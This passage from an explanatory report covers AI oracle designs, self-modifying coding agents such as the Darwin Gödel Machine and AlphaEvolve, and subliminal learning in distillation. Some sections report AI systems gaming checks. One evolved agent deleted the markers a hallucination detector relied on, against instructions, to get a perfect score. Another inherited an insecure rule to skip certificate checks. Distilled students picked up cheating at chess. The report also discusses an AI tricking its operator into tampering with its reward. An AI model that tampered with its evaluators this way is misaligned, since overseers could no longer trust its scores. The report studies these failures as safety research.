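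A stable forecast does not necessarily get the best score. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If a forecast of 50% + θ makes the chance of heads 70% + 0.2θ, then a forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance 75%. A forecast of 83% makes the true chance about 77%, so it is wrong by more than six points, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A system that minimises its errors in a world it can influence therefore has a reason to make that world more predictable.

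Developers may not notice this happening. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that any no-regret algorithm ends up in a stable equilibrium, possibly a random mixture of models, however people respond to the predictions. No-regret algorithms are a broad class of learning methods that do about as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight. In the equilibrium, the predictions look optimal partly because they have shaped the data, so a good accuracy record would not reveal the influence. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

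Whether a system learns to exploit its influence depends on how people train it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a news site's recommender that can improve its predictions of what readers will click by learning about them or by driving away the unpredictable ones. They built small tests to find out when a learning algorithm takes the second approach. In one, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with the basic training method it almost never did.

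Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Each still trained only on its immediate reward, but the selection had favoured those that invested in the future. Even without the outer loop, agents trained with a common algorithm called Q-learning cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five.

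Krueger and colleagues solved the problem in these tests by repeatedly moving the agents between copies of the game, so that another agent collected the benefit of each investment. This remedy did not work well in their simulated news site, where the outer loop produced more accurate recommenders but also changed readers' interests faster and further.

These were toy systems, but AI companies also select among models. A company that kept whichever version of its oracle had led to the most successful projects would be running an outer loop. The company could end up with an oracle that steers projects, even if it had trained every version only to answer the current question.

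### A sealed room and a short horizon

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to remove an AI's incentive to influence the outside world by combining a physical barrier with a short planning horizon. Their AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. It chooses its words to maximise only its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero. The AI's rewards for that episode are therefore fixed before its words can affect anything outside.

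The AI has to learn these facts from experience and might get them slightly wrong. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains. It could then gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the past as well as the correct one.

Cohen and colleagues favour the correct theory by penalising theories that need a lot of memory during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β to the power ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, 10 extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. Predicting events outside the room as well as inside it should take more memory, so a severe enough penalty should eliminate theories under which the AI would benefit from influencing the outside world. Cohen and colleagues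 proved that as β approaches 0, the probability that the AI eventually settles on harmless theories approaches 1.

The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the theories the AI considers. To ensure this, the AI must consider so many detailed theories that Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable". They also assume that every sufficiently accurate dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one. They offer limited evidence for this, having found that the more successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger simulated environments. Finally, they assume that no information leaves the closed room and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Even under these assumptions, the theorem covers only the AI's eventual behavior, and they give only informal reasons to expect it to be safe before then.

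The short horizon also makes the answers worse. The operator has to reward a proposed drug before anyone outside can test it, so the AI learns to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from convincing ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if a proposal turns out to be faulty, better-informed operators could return and ask for the strongest argument against the next one. Each correction would take at least one more episode.

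The operator eventually leaves with the answer. Cohen and colleagues mention proposing "a promising research agenda" as a task for which the AI would need a human judge. If the agenda is for capabilities research, it is just as useful to the company that follows it, even though the AI is indifferent to the outside world.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system built without goals, and compares it to earlier oracle designs. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data. Its inference machine estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over these theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. If two theories fit equally well and only one predicts that a drug is harmful, the system should report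 a substantial risk instead of assuming the other theory is right.

The system treats human writing as evidence about the world. If someone writes online that AI will never surpass people, the system records that they wrote this and estimates separately whether it is true. It keeps no memory between questions. In principle, every question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. If a question has an impossible premise, however, any probability would satisfy the training objective, so Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system reject such questions. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they would ask the system what will happen if its answer has no effect on the world, much as with the counterfactual oracle.

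A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a mathematical argument for the design's safety. It requires training to be "consequence-invariant", so the developer may not train the predictor on its own deployed outputs or select future predictors by what happened after people used earlier ones. This requirement is meant to keep the predictor honest, and it is in effect a firewall between the predictor's outputs and its training data. It would also forbid the outer loop that changed the agents' behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

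According to the argument, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among the predictors that training could start from, and nothing in the training rewards them, so under the paper's assumptions the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is small. But the design is incomplete, because the paper gives no algorithm for separating claims from facts, only a specification of what that step must achieve. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, adds in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor.

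Building such an agent would not be difficult. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a program could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, then take that action. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that if asked how to cure cancer, for example, the system might even include building an agentic AI among the steps.

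The post also argues that an AI forbidden to explore will always lag behind AIs that are allowed to, because data alone often cannot show what causes what. A commenter replied that data can reveal a lot about causes under modest assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system suggest the most informative experiments and that people carry them out. This keeps much of the scientific value, but research has to wait for people to run the experiments.

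One of the three main uses Bengio and colleagues propose for their system is helping researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. They argue that an untrustworthy agent doing this work might put a back door in the code, whereas people could trust an honest predictor. A strict firewall, which would keep the system's answers out of all AI development, would forbid this use. A looser one could make an exception for safety research, but someone would have to decide which questions qualify. An accurate account of how a future system would work could help people build it as well as make it safe.

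### Answers that a machine can check

In mathematics, users don't have to trust the oracle. They can require a formal proof, which a simple program called a proof checker can test to confirm that every step follows from the rules. The checker rejects a wrong argument, however persuasive it is. Users could even delete the proof unread and keep only the checker's verdict. They would then learn that the theorem is true without being exposed to anything else the AI wrote. They would still have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended.

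Results from late 2026 show that this works for very difficult problems. In November, OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, requires in a standard model of computation. Andreas Maier wrote in December that the program Lean had checked a proof of the result. Anthropic's model Claude found a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that a formal version had passed proof checkers.

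Progress is harder to confirm in sciences that depend on experiments. A proof checker cannot establish that a new drug works, because that depends partly on how patients' bodies respond. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reviewing 2025, found that the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short".

A firewall would need to check whether an idea will help anyone build a more capable AI, but nobody knows how to define that formally, since it depends on what readers do with the idea. The most direct test is to train a model using the idea and see whether the model improves, but if it does, the test has created a more capable AI, which the firewall was supposed to prevent.

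A correct answer can also be harmful. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The checker would accept a valid proof that some new method multiplies them much faster, and that method could make every later model cheaper to train. Users could reduce this risk by submitting only theorems from fields that seem remote from computing, but they would give up the most useful results.

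Without a checker, a company could rely on forecasts of harm. Bengio and colleagues' design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too high. A company could count faster capabilities research as a harm. But their safety argument applies to harms that require many coordinated errors by the predictor, while one honest, accurate answer might be enough to speed up development of the next model.

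## Experiments with AI systems that rewrite or retrain themselves

Researchers can partly test by experiment how much an AI's output can speed up the development of its successor. Since 2023, they have built small systems that change themselves and measured how much the changes improve the systems.

The classic theoretical design is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in the 2000s. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real systems. Even a change that seems certain to help a coding agent, such as adding a tool that runs tests, may confuse the agent if the tool was built for a different setup. Experimenters therefore replaced the proof with a trial, in which the system proposes a change to itself, runs the changed version on a set of tasks, keeps the change if the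 score rises, and repeats.

An early system of this kind was *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). It starts with a simple program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of any code it receives. The system then runs the improver on its own code. A new improver counts as better if the programs it works on score higher. When the researchers replaced the scoring function's code with a plain English description, the model found worthwhile improvements less often.

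### A coding agent that edits its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the cycle to a coding agent. The agent was a folder of Python code that called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed frozen. It began with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
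2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score has fallen.

The archive keeps weak agents because they sometimes lead to strong ones. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

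After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%. SWE-bench is a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some gap is expected when a search picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, because part of the winning score is luck.

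Many of the agent's changes to itself were ordinary conveniences. For example, it added a way to replace one line of a file instead of the whole file, and a way to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the self-improvement mattered by running a version in which the unchanged original agent made all the modifications. Benchmark scores rose early but soon levelled off, well below those of the full system. This suggests that the evolving agents had become better at improving agents, and not only at fixing bugs. A version without the archive also did worse, since each agent built on the latest one and a bad change handicapped all later agents.

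The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. An older model had helped build the evolved agent's scaffold, and neither model's weights changed, so a firewall that only froze weights would not have prevented the improvement.

### Gaming the score

The same system also found a way to cheat. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet works from a very long record, it sometimes writes a command and an invented result as plain text without running anything. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents that avoid this. Their software added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had imitated a tool call.

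One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as deleting invented tool calls from its output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the underlying problem remained.

The agents normally could not see the detector's code, and they cheated more often in runs where they could. But hiding the code was not enough to prevent cheating, because the agent could still edit the records that the detector read.

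Bad tasks can do lasting damage even if nobody tampers with the scoring. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that edits its own improvement procedure as well as the agent that does the tasks. Some benchmark tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects, so the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

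### Speeding up the successor's training

The agents in these experiments changed their own scaffolds, whereas AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, changes other programs, including some that Google uses to train its next models. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores any new version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system shows earlier programs and their scores to a pair of Gemini models, which propose edits. The system then runs each edited program, scores it and stores the result in a database from which it draws later examples.

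One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. A kernel is a small program that runs directly on a chip. The chip works faster if the software first cuts a large multiplication into blocks of the right size. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the sizes, timing each candidate on real chips. The search used half of a collection of realistic matrix shapes, and the engineers kept the other half to check the result. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. According to Novikov and colleagues, the system did in days what had taken engineers several months, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the earlier effort at weeks. Another AlphaEvolve program, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources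 on average.

These figures show a working feedback loop, since Gemini models sped up the training of Gemini models, but one turn of the loop had only a small effect. Making the kernel 23% faster saved 1% of the training time, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time, and even an instantaneous kernel would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. The loop compounds only if better models also find better savings. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, but they did not measure how much a faster training run improves the next round of discoveries.

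Google DeepMind's update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in designing its next AI chips. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. It gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the feedback loop between AlphaEvolve and Gemini has strengthened.

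### Learning by taking notes

A system can also improve by writing better notes. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba that revises only its instructions, its reusable guides to particular kinds of work, and its record of past mistakes. The model's weights and the surrounding control code stay fixed. The same model does the tasks and revises the notes, without help from a human expert or a stronger model.

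The experiment used the files of a fictional law firm, with 266 legal matters and 9,288 documents. The system first read the files and practised on tasks it made up. It then worked on 150 training tasks. Parallel copies of the model each took a group of tasks, diagnosed the failures, edited the notes, and kept an edit only if it fixed some failures without causing new ones. Another copy merged the results.

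In one test task, the system had to find the firm's latest signed merger agreement with a "no-shop" clause, which bars the seller from seeking other buyers. Before learning, the model accepted only clauses with that heading and picked the wrong deal. Afterwards, it also searched for "exclusivity" and "no solicitation", judged each clause by what it restricted, and found a later agreement.

An answer passed only if it met every criterion for its task. On 100 test tasks that the system had not learned from, the pass rate rose from 30% to 55% with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. The share of individual criteria met rose much less, from 80.0% to 84.1% with DeepSeek and from 83.2% to 84.4% with Qwen. Much of the gain therefore came from completing answers that were already nearly right. A single learner working through all the training tasks reached pass rates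 of only 43% with DeepSeek and 37% with Qwen.

The system ran for five rounds, but these results come from the second round with DeepSeek's model and the first with Qwen's. If the improvement had been accelerating, the last round would have produced the best results. Zhu and colleagues plan to train the model itself on the accumulated notes, which would move the improvement from the scaffold into the weights.

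### A ceiling for frozen weights

In each of these experiments, the weights of the model that proposed the changes stayed the same. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ask how capable such a system can become. They compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to a workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more but no change to the workshop makes them more dexterous.

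Their argument starts from a simple fact about sums. Suppose a system's quality has a score that starts at V₀ and can never exceed a ceiling B, and write η₁, η₂ and so on for the gain in each round. Then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If the score starts at 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.6, future gains can total at most 0.4. The system can keep improving forever only if the gains shrink towards zero, for example 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. For a system with frozen weights W, the ceiling is V\*(W), the best score possible with any scaffold the model can build. A higher score requires changing the weights or the model's architecture.

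A computer has checked the algebra, but the conclusion also depends on assumptions about real systems, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues present as unmeasured. The paper assumes that quality has a maximum, that a ceiling V\*(W) exists, and that no scaffold the model can build exceeds it. It also assumes that rewriting a scaffold can make new solutions reachable while the weights stay fixed. If so, a frozen system may improve in jumps on its way to the ceiling, and an auditor who checks only the weights will miss these jumps.

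The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence that scaffolds let a model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, since its score rose from 20% to 50% with the same weights. But part of its method was to make several attempts and choose the best, which may only find solutions that the original agent would also have found with enough tries. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment to separate the two explanations. Researchers would keep the model fixed and give it no tools, then the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write tools and keep them. At each stage they would count the tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If better scaffolds do not raise that count, they make the agent faster or more reliable but do not let it solve new tasks.

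The assumption of a ceiling is harder to judge. It holds trivially on a benchmark, because nobody can score more than 100%, but scientific discovery and AI research have no such maximum. Even if a ceiling exists, the theorem does not determine how high it is. Human brains have changed little in the past 10,000 years, but writing, mathematics and laboratories have greatly increased what people can do with them. The brain may well impose a limit, but people in the Stone Age could not have predicted how high it was just from knowing that it existed.

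A frozen model with enough computing power could get around the ceiling by training a better successor. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recognise a related problem, that a scaffold allowed to change the weights escapes the ceiling. Their example is SEAL, which trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data and then updates the weights with that data. SEAL got worse at earlier tasks as these updates accumulated, so permission to change the weights does not guarantee steady improvement. The frozen-weights argument holds for a firewall only if the system also cannot train other models.

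### Why the loops level off

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured how much an agent improves its work by repeatedly revising it. They gave two Claude models four rounds on each of 55 software problems. For the stronger model, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029, on a scale where 1 means passing every test. The decline fits their theory, but they point out that it could also have occurred because solved problems had no room left to improve and the remaining ones were harder.

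They found a similar pattern in 401 sessions of real AI-assisted programming: the amount of changed code tended to fall from one saved version to the next. But it had also fallen in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed, since people make large changes first and polish later whether or not they use AI.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) write that current self-improvement "consistently saturates", and suggest that AI systems have not yet crossed a threshold. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build their equals or better. The proposed threshold for AI is introspection, meaning that a system can simulate its own workings and use the result to decide what to change.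 A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can have access to its own complete description. The researchers grant that the theorem alone does not show that today's models fall short. They treat that claim as a judgement about how the models are built.

The evidence offered for saturation is a review of earlier experiments. In one from 2023, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers, which stopped improving after a few rounds. In another, from 2024, models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. These experiments tested old models on revising answers, which is a much weaker form of self-improvement than rewriting a scaffold. The review also cites model collapse, in which models get worse after training on earlier models' output, but that is a separate process.

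The review does support the narrower conclusion that self-improvement stalls without a reliable outside source of scores. It notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine depended on benchmarks and human-designed criteria. That system could not access its model's weights, so it lacked introspection in the paper's full sense, but it still more than doubled its score. The threshold, if it exists, applies to systems that improve entirely by themselves. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training without crossing that threshold, because people chose the targets and wrote the scoring functions.

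A flat curve can therefore mean that the model has reached its limit, that the benchmark has no solvable problems left, that the scores no longer distinguish good changes from bad ones, or that the researchers ran out of money. A developer could quickly remove some of these obstacles by writing a harder test. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run.

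### Weights, scaffold or evaluator

Freezing the weights would not have stopped the gains of the Darwin Gödel Machine or Recursa, so a firewall against self-modification would also have to cover the scaffold, though it is hard to define exactly what that includes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds itself new tools during a task. Many coding agents do something similar in ordinary work, such as writing a short script to isolate a fault. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no principled test for when such a script counts as a change to the scaffold.

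A more practical rule might limit what an agent keeps after a task. The agent could write any tools it liked during the task, and the developer would delete them at the end, much as Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. This would have blocked Recursa's notes and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. It would also make agents less useful, since customers want an assistant to remember how their office works. As a compromise, developers could keep such changes only after someone has reviewed them and tested the system again. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, AI companies' safety frameworks currently schedule new tests mostly around training, so changes to a scaffold between tests may go unnoticed.

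Locking the evaluator serves a different purpose, which is to keep the scores reliable. The case of the missing markers shows that this is necessary. The lock should cover the logs and test tasks as well as the scoring code. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, however, mention a design without a fixed evaluator, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

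An accurate evaluator does not slow self-improvement and probably speeds it up, because the system wastes less effort on false gains. To slow self-improvement, a developer would have to withhold the evaluator. For example, AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which someone has written a scoring function, so a company could supply one for packing delivery vans and refuse to supply one for Gemini's training time. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on ideas that would aid self-improvement, but it would become less effective as models learned to write good scoring functions themselves.

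None of these locks would have stopped AlphaEvolve from speeding up Gemini's training. Its weights were frozen, and people had written its evaluator. The improvement was in a separate program that engineers chose to install, so to block it, Google would have had to restrict what its engineers did with the output.

### From benchmarks to frontier training

Fixing a bug in a Python project is a small part of building a frontier model. It has a clear goal and a test that usually runs in minutes, while researchers training a new model must decide what to try and may wait weeks to learn whether it worked. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on testing each candidate. A month of training on 10,000 chips takes 7.2 million chip-hours, or 72,000 times as much. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds of trial and error would be infeasible at that scale, so an AI improving frontier training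 would have to rely on small experiments, whose results might not hold at full scale. None of the benchmarks here tests whether results from small experiments carry over to full-scale training.

The benchmarks also have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues note that developers have probably included SWE-bench problems in their models' training data. They add that recent models can do well on such tests with simpler scaffolds, so the 30-point gain with a model from 2024 may overstate what the same method would add today.

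Small experiments can also understate the effect of self-modification. University researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for two weeks with a model they could not retrain. A frontier developer can run many more trials, combine scaffold changes with new weights, and have its engineers discard changes that improved only the benchmark score.

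## Experiments on what AI outputs carry into training data

A developer can have its current model write some of the data used to train new weights. A firewall would have to keep those outputs out of every later training set. Recent experiments show that searching the data for anything that would help a successor and deleting it can fail, because a model can pick up a preference or a skill from seemingly unrelated text.

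### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. In the simplest kind of distillation, a teacher model writes answers and a student model trains to predict them. The student trains only on the tokens the software picked.

Developers can give the student more information by supplying the teacher's probabilities as well. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "fox", while the student's figures are 20%, 50% and 30%. Write p for the teacher's probability of each word and q for the student's. Training then reduces the gap

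L = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all the words

which is about 0.40 here and reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A single sampled word would have shown the student only that "cat" was a reasonable choice.

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the text and the teacher model's probabilities for each token serve as scores, so the student never trains on text the teacher generated.

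### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on traits unrelated to the training text, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment.

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher receives a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and continues the sequence with up to 10 more.
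3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining sequences. It never receives the instruction about cats.

Feng and colleagues trained one student on 25,800 sequences through an adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights, and this one had rank 1, the lowest possible. After training, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. When they let training change all the weights instead, the figure was 3%.

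*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a control with a different base model, Qwen. If the numbers had contained a coded message about owls that any model could read, the Qwen model should have picked it up too.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its preference for cats depends on a, and its output on the number task is a + b. Giving the teacher a stronger preference for cats raises a by 1, which also raises its output on the number task by 1. The student still has the original weights, so its output is 1 too low. Training splits the correction equally and raises each weight by 0.5. The student then matches the teacher on the number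 task and has gained half of the teacher's added preference for cats. If the student were built on a different base model, its output might be b − a, and the same correction would lower a.

The general argument is similar. Write Δ for the teacher's change in weights, and J for the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. A training step of size α moves the student's weights by αJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

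Δ · (αJᵀJΔ) = α|JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. The step therefore takes the student towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change has any effect on the outputs in the training data. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the first step from the shared starting point, while real training takes thousands.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect persists over multiple training steps. Their teacher was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student trained on images of random noise to match only the spare outputs, but learned to recognise 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's updates overlapped only slightly with updates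 that would improve digit recognition, but the overlap was positive on 78% of training steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. They could remove the overlap only because they had labelled digits and knew which skill to block.

### Attempts to find the limits

Later experiments weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small student models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a chosen animal, and trained control students on numbers from models without that preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students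 was 35 percentage points. For Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and training data order, the share was 19% and the median gain 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between different architectures.

Using a new base model therefore greatly reduces the transfer but does not eliminate it. These models were very small, though, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability.

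In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (LoRA is the usual kind of adapter), Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the effect matters much in practice. In their tests it disappeared when training could change all the weights, and it was sensitive to the wording around a question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the standard instruction used in its training, but in only 13% without it. The original model mentioned them in 9%.

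Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling adapter ranks, but when Feng and colleagues tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. Feng and colleagues also found that more data strengthens the effect, and that producing it by training all the weights takes orders of magnitude more data than training a rank-2 adapter. AI companies train on far more than 25,800 examples, so failing to find the effect at that scale is weak evidence that their models would not show it.

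Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that can be added to a model's internal activity. Instructing the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector, and the student learns a similar one. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The student also did not pick up a love of raccoons or frogs, which the researchers could not induce with a vector. This would also explain why transfer between different models is weak, since they represent the same concept with different vectors.

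### From preferences to skills

For a firewall against self-improvement, the transfer of skills matters more than the transfer of favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The fine-tuned model then answered 11,000 general instructions, and a filter removed anything about spelling or counting letters. A student model trained on the remaining answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time.

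Practice at answering instructions does not explain the gain. In a version of the experiment with a different adapter, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions reached 26.6%.

The original model could already count letters, though badly. To test a new skill, Dubiński and colleagues randomly generated a small neural network and taught the teacher to predict its outputs. When a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the teacher's text alone learned the format of the answers but did no better than guessing the average. In these tests, ordinary text strengthened a weak skill but did not pass on a new one. An AI company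 has access to its own models' probabilities, so a rule that covered only text would leave out the more effective way to pass on skills.

Behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat in a computer chess task, then trained students on number sequences it had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Nobody has tested whether the ability to do AI research transfers this way. In all of these experiments, the teacher and student shared a base model, and the students remained worse than their teachers.

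A teacher model can also influence a student without writing anything. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation with a teacher trained to give harmful advice. The students wrote their own answers to harmless questions, and the teacher only scored the tokens. The students still became misaligned, more strongly than students trained directly on the teacher's text.

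Feng and colleagues also tested logit-linear selection, in which the teacher only helps to choose from existing data. The data are pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. For each pair, the researchers measure how much more the teacher favours the preferred answer when given an instruction such as "You love owls". They keep the pairs with the largest increases, and a student trained on those pairs can acquire the instructed bias. A company that used its newest model to sort old human writing could therefore pass on some of that model's traits, even if the model wrote none of the data.

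### Does training on AI text spoil a model?

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models get worse when trained on AI outputs, a decline it calls model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and after enough generations the outputs become nearly uniform. If training on AI outputs always had this effect, developers would have their own reason to keep them out of training data.

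A small example shows how variety is lost. Suppose a training set has 100 descriptions of birds, and one of them describes a kiwi. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new descriptions, each with a 1% chance of being about a kiwi. The chance that none is about a kiwi is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no kiwi descriptions in its training data and cannot write one. If some kiwi descriptions remain, there is a similar risk of losing them in the next generation. Since a bird that drops out can't return, eventually only one kind is left. The chance that it is the kiwi is 1%, the same as the kiwi's original share.

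Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models were worse at predicting real articles. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that old text stays on the web when new AI text appears. They trained a series of small models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous training set, errors grew from one generation to the next. When they added the new stories to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. In the bird example, this would mean keeping the original description of the kiwi in every training set.

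They also proved a version of this result for a simple kind of statistical model. Each generation introduces a fresh error. If the data are replaced each time, every error counts in full, so after n generations the total is proportional to

1 + 1 + 1 + … = n

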